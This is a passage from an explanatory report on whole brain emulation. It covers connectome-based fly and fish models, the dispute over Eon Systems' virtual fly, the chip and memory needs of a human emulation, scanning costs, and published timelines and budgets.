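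These models predict activity without reproducing its causes. They have no body, and the video model did not represent what the fish was seeing. The recordings captured about one image a second, roughly a hundredth of the speed of the fastest neurons. The benchmark will be more useful for emulation once the same fish's finished connectome is available, because researchers can then measure how much knowing the wiring improves predictions.

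A smaller study suggests that a wiring map can help predict neural activity. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

### What a fly's wiring can predict

Shiu and colleagues provide the best evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about function. Their fly model has only one free parameter, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They activated the virtual neurons that taste sugar and monitored MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one out of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

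They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, four did. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. However, most neurons have no effect on the proboscis, so a rule that always predicted "no" would have scored 87%.

Some of the less obvious predictions are more impressive. Biologists had thought that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was strong. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model correctly predicted that only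 the first group would strongly activate the cell.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment. Without the 106-type screen, 84% did. The model's neurons are silent unless stimulated, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect, even though in a living fly it can quiet a neighbour that was already active. The model also did badly on a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides. It doesn't represent hunger, hormones or learning, and it can't show how the fly's behaviour would change with experience.

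### The fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called the fly a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy". Andregg also acknowledged that it could not form long-term memories.

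The 91% almost certainly comes from the earlier study, because it matches the share of tested predictions that Shiu and colleagues got right, and Andregg cites their model in the same announcement. Neither the announcement nor Eon's later technical account mentions any test comparing the virtual fly's behaviour with a living fly's. So the figure measures how often a brain model without a body correctly predicted the results of particular experiments, mostly on feeding.

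Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the demonstration works. Sugar or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. One sets the walking speed and two others control steering. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

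Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons should affect the body. They took the body from NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation, along with controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. A living fly has over 1,000 command neurons, and its nerve cord turns their signals into leg movements. The brain activity in the video includes activity from a model of the visual system, which Eon calls somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

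Critics focused on how little the brain model had to do. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay posted later that month, argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video by telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown similar behaviour without a connectome. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the brain emulation nonprofit Carboncopies Foundation, adds that the ready-made controllers can turn even faulty signals into plausible steps. The Foundation wants developers to validate an emulation by comparing its internal activity with a living brain's.

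In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested a related worry by connecting the wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. Signals from 148 sensors in the body went at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network learned, by trial and error, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The fly walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues conclude that lifelike behaviour is no evidence of a lifelike brain, and that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

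Eon's somewhat different method used command neurons with known roles in living flies, and the shuffling test by Shiu and colleagues shows that the route from sugar to feeding depends on the fly's actual wiring. So that wiring may well partly determine which behaviour the brain model produces, but the video can't show whether it does. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said that nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network until the company published the specifics. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the code linking brain to body was still unreleased, though Eon was already planning a mouse emulation.

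People close to Eon have accepted part of the criticism. Philip Shiu, who now leads its engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that "embodied model" might be a better name. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, had warned against announcing an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Andregg answers that uploading comes in degrees. But by that standard, as the essay points out, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload.

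### Three ways to find the missing rules

Zanichelli and colleagues favour learning how structure relates to function in small animals, then applying that relationship to larger ones. Researchers would record neural activity in a worm, fish or fly, stimulate its neurons one by one, and map the same animal's wiring and molecules. If neurons with a certain shape and certain receptors always respond in a certain way, a scan of a mouse or human brain would be enough to set the emulation's parameters. Expansion microscopy helps because it can label the receptors.

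Very few datasets so far combine structure and activity from the same animal. The relationship between the two may also not transfer well between worms and other animals, since many worm neurons use graded signals instead of spikes. A scan shows a synapse's current state, so estimating its strength is easier than predicting how it will change.

Another option is to measure the rules directly in huge numbers of cultured neurons. Technicians would grow the neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a controlled way, preserve them after a set time and read out their molecules. A rough estimate is $30 to $100 per measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Each measurement destroys the cells, so it gives the outcome at only one moment.

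No one knows how many measurements an emulation would need. To use invented numbers, testing 1,000 types of neuron with 10 patterns of input, in 10 chemical environments, at 10 points in time, would take a million measurements. If two more factors mattered, with 10 settings each, it would take a hundred million. Much of this work would need doing only once, because people probably differ far more in their wiring than in the rules their neurons follow. Genetic differences do affect learning, though, so a faithful copy of one person might need some extra work.

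The remaining possibility is to calculate the rules from chemistry. Bartol and colleagues simulated one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bulge on which a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 hours on one processor core. Plasticity takes 100 to 1,000 times longer than those ten seconds and may involve 10 to 100 times as much chemistry, so one virtual measurement would take between 2.4 million and 240 million core-hours. Using graphics chips might reduce the cost to between $20,000 and $2 million.

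A simulation records every molecule at every moment, so it may be as informative as 10 to 100 laboratory measurements. Even so, getting the same information would cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much by simulation as in the laboratory. Better algorithms could greatly reduce that cost, but they can't shorten the one to three months that neurons in a dish usually take to mature.

### Can machine learning fill the gaps?

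Instead of measuring everything, many researchers fix what they know, such as the wiring, and use software to find values for the rest that reproduce recorded activity or behaviour. This can work well. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained it on a visual task. The trained network predicted how the real neurons respond to motion.

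The objection is that the result is then less of a copy. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as matching the brain's internal rules as well as its outputs, and very different rules can fit the same recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passively recording a brain often isn't enough to determine the values. Software will still assign values, and the model may then behave correctly in familiar conditions but wrongly in new ones. If the missing values in a copy of a particular person come from other people's brains, the copy will also tend towards the average wherever that person's data run out.

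How much this matters depends on how much error a brain can tolerate, which readers debated in the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. One pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections, round off numbers or add noise, and argued that brains ought to be at least as robust because they evolved in noisy conditions. Another replied that such errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, while a missing chemical pathway would push every neuron in the same direction. This commenter gave the example of LSD, which has dramatic effects at a dose that puts only about ten molecules in the brain for each synapse. The first commenter answered that LSD visibly changes even a small group of neurons in a dish, so a modest set of laboratory checks would catch a mistake of that size.

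That answer is persuasive for effects that show up quickly in a dish, but weaker for plasticity, where an error might appear only after months of sleep, stress and new experience. It also depends on somebody thinking to run the right check.

Researchers can test whether the model is still a copy of the brain after they fill in the gaps. They would fit the unknown values to one set of experiments, then predict what happens when they stimulate or silence neurons in ways that weren't part of that set. They would also repeat the whole procedure with scrambled wiring, a control that Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested to The Transmitter. If the model predicts much better with the real wiring, it is using the brain's structure and not just the flexibility of the software. No whole-brain model has passed such a test for learning. The test would require recordings of synapses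 across the brain before and after an animal learns something, and none exist at that scale.

### How long this stage could take

Planners can estimate how long it will take to map a brain by dividing its volume by the speed of a microscope. They can't make a similar estimate for building a functional model because nobody knows how much detail it needs. It might need little more than the wiring and a catalogue of cell types, or it might also need the state of dozens of molecules at every synapse, the non-neuronal cells, and the chemicals that drift between cells.

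Small animals are the cheapest place to find out which features a model needs. A team could build the most detailed worm model possible, remove one feature at a time, and see when the behaviour or learning goes wrong. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed working out what every neuron in the worm does. This would take thousands of hours of experiments, and they did not publish a budget. Any answer would then need checking in a mammal.

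The uncertainty also affects when a human scan can begin. The scan destroys the brain, so researchers have to decide beforehand which molecules to label. If they later learn that another receptor was essential, they can't label it in that brain. More microscopes would not shorten the wait for a human scan. Before scanning a person, a careful project would probably want a mouse emulation that learns normally for weeks or months.

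## The computers a human emulation would need

Chips are the only technology emulation needs that another industry is already paying to improve. AI companies have bought so many that a machine large enough to run a first human emulation probably exists. Cheap or very fast emulations are much further off, and the plan to have emulations work on AGI safety needs them to be both.

### Simple neurons and detailed ones

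The amount of computing depends on how much biological detail the model has to include. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom calculated what a human brain would need at several levels of detail, including these:

| Level of detail | Operations per second, in real time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Network of simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 terabytes |
| Neurons divided into electrical compartments | 10²² | 10,000 terabytes |
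| Compartments plus small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million terabytes |
| Compartments plus proteins | 10²⁶ | 10 million terabytes |

They expected a $1 billion machine to reach the first of these levels between 2008 and 2023, depending on how fast prices fell. The later date was about right. El Capitan, a supercomputer of a class that typically costs about $600 million, reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2024. The same method puts the second level between 2022 and 2049.

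Zanichelli and colleagues explain why more detailed neuron models require much more computation. Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand, and dividing the cell into compartments multiplies that number again. Their more detailed scenario gives each neuron five compartments and includes synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use, but it omits the lasting synaptic changes involved in learning.

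Running that scenario in real time takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It assumes five compartments per neuron, which may turn out to be too few. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate for a compartment model is 700 times higher, mainly because they assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron.

### Why memory runs out first

Synapses account for about 98% of the work. A human brain has about 170 trillion of them, and the software updates each one every tenth of a millisecond, at about eight operations a time:

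170 × 10¹² synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 steps a second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second on this sort of irregular work. At that speed, the emulation would need about 200,000 chips. The H100's advertised speed is much higher, but it comes from circuits built for the dense grids of numbers in AI models, which are little use here.

In practice, even 200,000 chips would be far too slow. Each synapse takes up 16 bytes, so reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 exabytes (27 billion billion bytes) every second. An H100 reads its memory at about 3 terabytes a second, so the emulation would need around nine million H100s, and their arithmetic circuits would be idle most of the time, waiting for data.

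Most of that reading is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, and almost nothing happens at a synapse between spikes. Event-driven software ignores a synapse until a spike arrives, then calculates all at once how its state has changed since the last one. This takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but it happens perhaps once a second instead of 10,000 times, so the work per synapse falls about 800-fold. The saving for the whole brain is probably only 10- to 50-fold, because the neurons still need updating at every step and keeping track of the spikes takes work too.

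After that, the arithmetic would need only about 5,000 chips, but storing the synapses would take more. The extra values each synapse needs for learning double its size to about 32 bytes, which makes 5 petabytes for the whole brain. Storing some numbers less precisely reduces this to 3.5 petabytes, which would fill about 44,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

Lower estimates, of 10,000 to 20,000 chips, assume that developers can also delete the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work afterwards, and some of those synapses might matter in a copy of a particular person. If the values used for learning need full precision, the total rises to about 56,000 chips. A figure of 20,000 is convenient for rough calculations but somewhat optimistic.

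This imbalance between arithmetic and memory has been growing for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

### The largest runs so far

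The best-known human-scale brain simulation took place at Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion fixed synapses on 14,012 GPUs, the chips most AI systems use. They estimated the wiring from scans of one researcher's brain, which show roughly how regions connect but do not show single neurons.

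This model's often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time was its slowest case. It took 119 seconds to compute one second of brain time when neurons fired about 30 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 times, and 65 seconds at 7. Human cortical neurons usually average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second, but rates that low would make the model only a little faster. Extending the line through the two faster results gives about 53 seconds even if no neurons fired.

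Lu and colleagues say that memory access and communication limit their model's scale and precision. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, or less than five bytes per synapse. Schons also attributes the slowness mainly to chips waiting for messages from one another.

The simulated brain activity matched the researcher's resting scans with an average correlation of 0.93. But this is weak evidence that the individual neurons behave correctly, because Lu and colleagues had tuned the model to those scans, and a version with only 200 million neurons produced very similar signals.

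A larger run followed in 2026 on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated the same number of simple neurons with 100 trillion fixed synapses. They used 18,432 of the machine's nodes and sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' peak speed. The messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, whereas network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Their software bundles messages and sends them mainly to the processes that need them. It also sends many of them while the processors are still calculating, which is possible because the model includes the time nerve signals take to travel. The whole messaging system improved performance by 59% to 262% over standard methods.

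Feng and colleagues saved even more memory with a method that would not work for an emulation. Their simulated synapses are random and never change, so the software can regenerate them from a stored formula whenever a neuron fires. In a test on just under 1% of the brain's regions, a more compact index reduced memory use to 65% of the usual amount, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 22%. An emulation would have to store every synapse, because a scanned brain's synapses are particular to that brain and change as it learns.

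### Price and speed

Cloud providers rent H100s for about $2 an hour each. A 20,000-chip emulation would therefore cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year if run continuously. An emulation that kept every synapse would need 44,000 chips and cost $88,000 an hour.

An emulation running on 20,000 chips could reach at most about five times human speed. Each chip would handle about 4.3 million neurons and take 11 microseconds to update them. In real time, each step can take 100 microseconds, which is plenty. At five times real time, the limit is 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for the synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times real time, the limit is 10 microseconds, less than the neurons alone require.

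Nobody has come close to that in practice. Running at five times real time would be more than 300 times faster than Fudan's best result. The emulation would also have more complicated neurons than Fudan's simulation, over three times as many synapses, and the ability to learn. Newer chips would help, since an H100 has five times the memory of the GPUs Fudan used, but the software would also need to improve a great deal.

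Even at the full fivefold speed, an hour of the emulation's thinking would cost $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for an hour of a senior expert's time. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, assuming 8 to 16 chips per copy. An emulation would be worth the money only if the job needed a particular person's judgement or values.

### What a thousandfold speedup would take

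In an early proposal, Salamon imagined emulations thinking a thousand times faster than living people. Sandberg and Bostrom had previously expected early emulations to run close to real time.

Getting from five times to a thousand times human speed requires a 200-fold improvement. If the past growth rates continued, processors would take about 10 years to improve that much, memory speed about 22 years, and connections between chips about 31.

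A project could also use more chips. About 4.6 million H100s, at roughly $9 million an hour, would supply enough arithmetic for a thousandfold speedup. But each step would then last a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and a single hop across LineShine's network takes about ten times as long. Because of nerve delays, most signals would have more than one step to arrive (the average delay in Feng and colleagues' model was 76 steps). Neurons with very short delays between them would still have to share a chip or sit on neighbouring ones.

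Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's layout and compute mostly when spikes arrive, might suit emulation better. Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the human brain's synapse count would take about 1,300 such systems. Detailed neuron models are also hard to adapt to these chips because their voltages change continuously.

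Once the software is event-driven, most of the remaining arithmetic comes from the neurons. Replacing five-compartment cells with simpler leaky integrate-and-fire ones would cut that arithmetic roughly a hundredfold or more. In theory, 20,000 chips could then run the emulation at about 50 times real time if communication kept up. It may well not, since Fudan's model used neurons this simple and still ran far below real time. It is also unclear whether such simple neurons can reproduce a person.

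A more drastic option is distillation, training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith gave a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for matching the brain's abilities, a rate that about 15 H100s could reach. But his estimate is for doing the same tasks by any method, and copying a particular brain may take much more.

Distillation also requires running the slow emulation first to produce training data. Capturing how a person's opinions develop over a year might take a year of the emulation's experience, which would take ten weeks and cost $70 million at five times real time. The resulting network might be a simulation rather than an emulation, in which case there would be less reason to expect it to keep the person's motives in unfamiliar situations.

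### Whether hardware would delay emulation

Hardware is unlikely to limit when the first emulation can run. In 2024 the AI company xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs, with enough memory for two human emulations that keep all their synapses or five that do not. Schons estimates that emulating a mouse brain with the simplest neuron models would take only about 20 GPUs, which would cost around $40 an hour to rent. Schons and most others planning an emulation would run short of biological data long before they ran short of chips.

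A first demonstration could also be slow. At Fudan's speeds, a minute of human behaviour would take one to two hours to compute, which is acceptable for an experiment but would be a serious problem for testing whether the emulation learns normally. A month-long test at 1/65 of real time would take more than five years, so developers would need close to real-time speed before they could trust the emulation with important work.

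Hardware limits how many early emulations there could be. According to one forecast based on chip production, the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. One percent of that stock would run 20 emulations at the end of 2026, or 50 a year later. At five times human speed, 20 emulations would do as much thinking as 100 people working around the clock, for about $7 billion a year.

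A hundred exceptionally well-chosen researchers might make a real difference to AGI safety if they had several years. If emulations of them started work one year before AGI, each would get five years of thought. Emulation projects would compete with AI developers for chips, unless a pause restricted AI training but exempted emulation. More and cheaper chips would allow more emulations, but without a pause they would also help AI developers reach AGI sooner.

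## Budgets and dates proposed for an accelerated programme

Several people have tried to set a budget and a date for a programme, based on the costs of mapping, modelling and computing. For a human brain, their dates range from 2028 into the next century, and their estimates for the scan alone range from under $100 million to about $100 billion. They disagree partly because they have different end goals, and partly because they are estimating the cost of equipment that nobody has built yet.

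### Fish, mouse, human

Schons has published the most complete plan. It starts with a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, most likely that of a larval zebrafish or an insect. Schons thinks this would cost about $100 million and take three to eight years, finishing between 2029 and 2034. The money would pay for a production line that records the activity of several whole brains and then maps the same brains. Researchers could then vary the data that go into the model to find out which kinds improve it. The first fish dataset of this sort has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper.

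If that works, Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human emulation to cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50. A human emulation would then cost hundreds of billions of dollars and arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

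The plan ends with a generic human brain, but it is less clear whether that brain could learn. Schons says any viable emulation must include plasticity. But the minimum standard in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* covers only the neurons and their wiring, types and spiking, so a model with fixed synapses could meet it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 strategy memo, interprets Schons's dates as applying to a fixed-synapse model. If so, a human emulation might first run in the late 2040s, and one that could do a researcher's job would come later.

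The summary sheet of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* sorts possible projects by the size of the cheque they would need:

| Funding | Examples |
|---|---|
| $100,000 and up | Roadmaps, workshops, a catalogue of existing datasets |
| $1 million and up | Filling gaps in recordings of worms, flies and fish; labelling 100 kinds of molecule in brain tissue |
| $10 million and up | Recording and scanning 5 to 20 individual insects; mapping 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain |
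| $100 million and up | An insect-scale emulation; a first mouse connectome; testing whether structure predicts function |
| $1 billion and up | A mouse emulation; partial human connectomes; a robotic "BrainFab" |
| $10 billion and up | A human emulation, run by a coalition on the scale of CERN, about a decade or more from now |

These are minimum amounts for separate projects, so funding both the insect emulation and the mouse connectome would take at least $200 million. The sheet also lists the insect-scale project in the "low $100Ms", somewhat above the $100 million in Schons's essay.

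Each stage costs roughly ten or more times as much as the one before. This suits a cautious funder, who could spend the first $100 million and learn a great deal about whether the next billion is worth spending. But waiting for each result before funding the next stage takes years, which makes the approach much less suited to a race against AGI.

### Pricing one human scan

Zanichelli and colleagues have also published a cost calculator, the Guesstimator. A user picks an animal and an imaging method and gets an itemised budget. Every formula and input is public, so users can change any number they think is wrong and see how the total changes.

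We can do the same kind of calculation by hand for a human brain, using inputs from the 2026 memo. To scan one brain in one year by combining LICONN's sample preparation with optics as fast as ExA-SPIM's, a project would need 16,000 microscopes at $175,000 to $250,000 each. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and each block would take about 1.5 hours of handling, or 2.5 hours with several rounds of staining. At 2,000 hours per person a year, the work would require 900 or 1,500 technicians, and the table below assumes they cost $100,000 each. The compressed images would take up about 10 exabytes, and storing them on the project's own hardware would cost $100 million to $500 million.

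| Item | One round of staining | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | $2.8–4.0 billion | $11.2–16.0 billion |
| Technicians | $0.09 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Storage | $0.1–0.5 billion | $0.4–2.0 billion |
| Total | $3.0–4.6 billion | $11.8–18.2 billion |

Four rounds of labelling cost about four times as much as one because the project needs four times as many microscopes to finish within the year. One round can label four to six kinds of molecule, and repeated rounds can label up to 20. Nobody knows how many kinds matter to a synapse, and the answer makes a difference of around $10 billion to the cost. Renting cloud storage would cost about $2.4 billion a year for a single round. The total leaves out chemicals, repairs and buildings, and it assumes that software does all the proofreading. Measuring the rules by which neurons change could add $100 million to $10 billion.

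The memo's author wrote the main text but credits most of the appendices to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the account of tissue processing contains at least two mistakes. It allows 6.5 hours to image each block, but LICONN takes that long to image a thousandth of the volume. Even with the faster optics, a block would take about five days. The memo also gives the width of an expanded block as 16 centimetres, but a one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold would be 1.6 centimetres wide. This makes the estimate of laboratory space a thousand times too large. Neither mistake affects the number of microscopes, which comes from a separate calculation.

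### Why the totals disagree

Schons puts the first human wiring map at about $100 billion, with later ones in the tens of billions. The memo puts an optimised scan at about $4 billion. Both estimates assume that software has taken over the proofreading, so that assumption can't explain the gap.

Schons starts from a first mouse connectome costing a few hundred million dollars and multiplies by a thousand, assuming microscopes and storage stay at today's prices. The memo counts the microscopes needed for a human brain and multiplies by the price of one. For a mouse, the memo's method gives about seven microscopes for a year, costing less than $2 million. The two methods therefore differ by a factor of about a hundred even for a mouse.

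The memo's figure is best read as a minimum price for imaging hardware, if the untested combination of methods works. A project would also need to pay for development, failed samples, staff and data processing. Payne forecasts that imaging a mouse brain with light microscopes would cost $20 million to $30 million, which lies between the two and is more than ten times the cost implied by the memo's method.

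Schons's figure is cruder because it multiplies by a thousand, which roughly matches the ratio of neuron numbers, while imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. But a project buying tens of thousands of identical microscopes should pay far less for each than a laboratory does now. Schons must expect prices to fall a lot, because the tens of billions for a complete human emulation is less than the $100 billion for the map alone.

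The cost also depends on how long the scan takes. The memo's estimate for the hardware is $4 billion, falling to about $1 billion if the project spreads the scan over the three to five years that the equipment lasts, and rising to about $10 billion if it finishes as quickly as possible.

### Faster plans

The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of about thirty researchers, gives three conditions for the strategy to work. AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to bring emulation forward significantly, and the effort must not create other risks or ethical problems.

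Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, gave the boldest talk, suggesting that a human upload might be possible within five years, by 2028. He said a scan of every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. Transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, would practise on simpler brains and then learn to translate the human brain's structure into function. At ExA-SPIM's price, however, $100 million would buy 400 to 570 microscopes, which would cover 2% to 4% of a human brain in a year, even with the untested combination of methods.

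David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, asked how to achieve uploading if AGI were ten years away. Dalrymple rejected electron microscopy with the usual membrane stains and "neural dust", tiny implants that report on neurons by ultrasound, and proposed using expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies to identify the receptors at each synapse. Experiments on slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish, would help link structure to function, and AI would fill in missing values. Sandberg and others later examined the plan in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, including whether the lack of a way to barcode neurons would block it. E11 Bio's barcoding method has since removed part of that obstacle.

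Other speakers described problems that a faster scan wouldn't fix. Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation warned that the number of possible parameter combinations grows explosively and that small errors accumulate, so a project needs ways to test its model as well as more data. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, pointed out that most talks had ignored glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. There are few computational models of what these cells do. Participants voted for the most promising projects, and the top three received grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The winner was a survey comparing scanning methods.

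Eon Systems, the start-up behind the virtual fly, has the most ambitious schedule of the current emulation groups discussed here. It aims to emulate a mouse within two years, and its co-founder has suggested five to ten years for a human. Counting from the fly's release in March 2026, that means a mouse by 2028 and a human between 2031 and 2036. But the American programme to map mouse brains hopes to have scanned only about a thirtieth of one by 2028, and even on Schons's optimistic estimate, a complete map would take about five years. So Eon would have to map a mouse brain far faster than anyone else expects to, or work from an incomplete map and infer the rest. Working from an incomplete map might produce an interesting model, but it would not meet the definition of a whole brain emulation in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, which requires at least 95% of the neurons.

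### Where the 2064 date comes from

People often quote 2064 as the expected date for human emulation. That date comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), a Future of Humanity Institute working paper. The dates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap are for when someone could afford a large enough computer, which is only one of the requirements.

Sandberg's model has three requirements, and emulation arrives when the slowest is ready:

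T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For each run, the model draws a level of biological detail, a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computer prices, which together give the hardware date. Serious research on scanning starts at a random time within the next 30 years and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. Learning how to turn a scan into a working model starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more, with a spread of 30 years.

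Sandberg ran this simulation 100,000 times. A quarter of the successful runs had finished by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had finished before 2040.

The 2064 median leaves out the fifth of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. If those runs count as failures, the model reaches a 50% chance of emulation at around 2072. The result also depends heavily on how computer prices develop. An earlier version used different price data and gave 2059. In *Computing cost floor soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Sandberg had assumed in that version that prices would soon hit a floor. When Sandberg tried a simple exponential curve with no floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because the curve followed the slower long-run trend and missed the rapid gains after 2000.

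Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the successful runs. Since then AI companies have built machines that are probably large enough for a fairly detailed emulation, so the hardware forecast is out of date for the simpler neuron models. The rest of the forecast consists of Sandberg's guesses about scanning and neuroscience, and he advised taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt". The model does suggest that a well-funded programme could help by starting right away, since serious research otherwise starts on average in 2029, 15 years after the paper appeared.

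Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, sketched four scenarios and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation arrives by 2063. One of their two largest uncertainties was whether tiny probes could be developed to collect data inside a living brain. Current plans mostly avoid the need for such probes by inferring function from dead tissue, which has its own difficulties. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, criticised forecasts of this period for considering only some of the technologies that emulation depends on, since any one left out might be the slowest to develop.

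In October 2025, 173 forecasters on Metaculus, a site that collects predictions from the public, had a central estimate of November 2073 for the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). Forecasters on a related question gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters, one reason respondents gave for their timelines was that they expected emulation in the distant future.

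| Source | Finishing line | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntyre, 2023 workshop | Human upload | 2028 | Under $100 million for the scan |
| Eon Systems | Mouse | About 2028 | Not given |
| Eon's co-founder | Human | 2031–2036 | Not given |
| Schons | Fewer than a million neurons | 2029–2034 | About $100 million |
| Schons | Mouse | 2030s, or ten years later | $1–10 billion |
| Schons | Generic human | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Tens to hundreds of billions |
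| Eth and colleagues | Human, with memories and skills | By 2063 | Not given |
| Sandberg | Human, if feasible | Median 2064 | Up to $1 billion for the computer |
| Metaculus | Human brain "in full" | November 2073 | Not given |

The early dates come from people describing what they would do with enough money and some luck. Sandberg and the Metaculus forecasters were predicting what will happen, allowing for the chance that nobody makes a serious effort for decades. A well-funded programme might therefore succeed before 2064 or 2073, but still long after 2030.

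### Who has money at stake

Eon and Nectome are companies working in or near brain emulation, and an early date helps them attract investors and customers. That is a good reason to give their schedules less weight, particularly as neither schedule comes with a public budget for the whole project.

The *State of Brain Emulation* team discloses smaller interests. Philip Shiu, one of the five authors, owns shares in Eon and now leads its engineering. Schons owns MxSchons GmbH, the consultancy that coordinated the report and managed the authors' funds. The company is also listed as a funder of the project, alongside Fieldcrest and the Foresight Institute. Michael Andregg of Eon and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio are among the 41 outside contributors. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend long-term funding for start-ups and focused research organisations (nonprofits set up to solve one technical problem),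 which would benefit groups like Eon and E11.

None of this makes the figures wrong, and Schons's wide error bars don't suggest an attempt to sell the programme. Schons also reports becoming less certain that emulation would help with the risks of advanced AI, which was the original reason for looking into it.

### The genome and the Human Brain Project

Supporters of a large programme favour the Human Genome Project as a precedent. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genome in 15 years for about $3 billion, and it finished in 2003, two years early and slightly under budget. Sandberg modelled brain scanning on it, so the simulation allows about a decade for that step.

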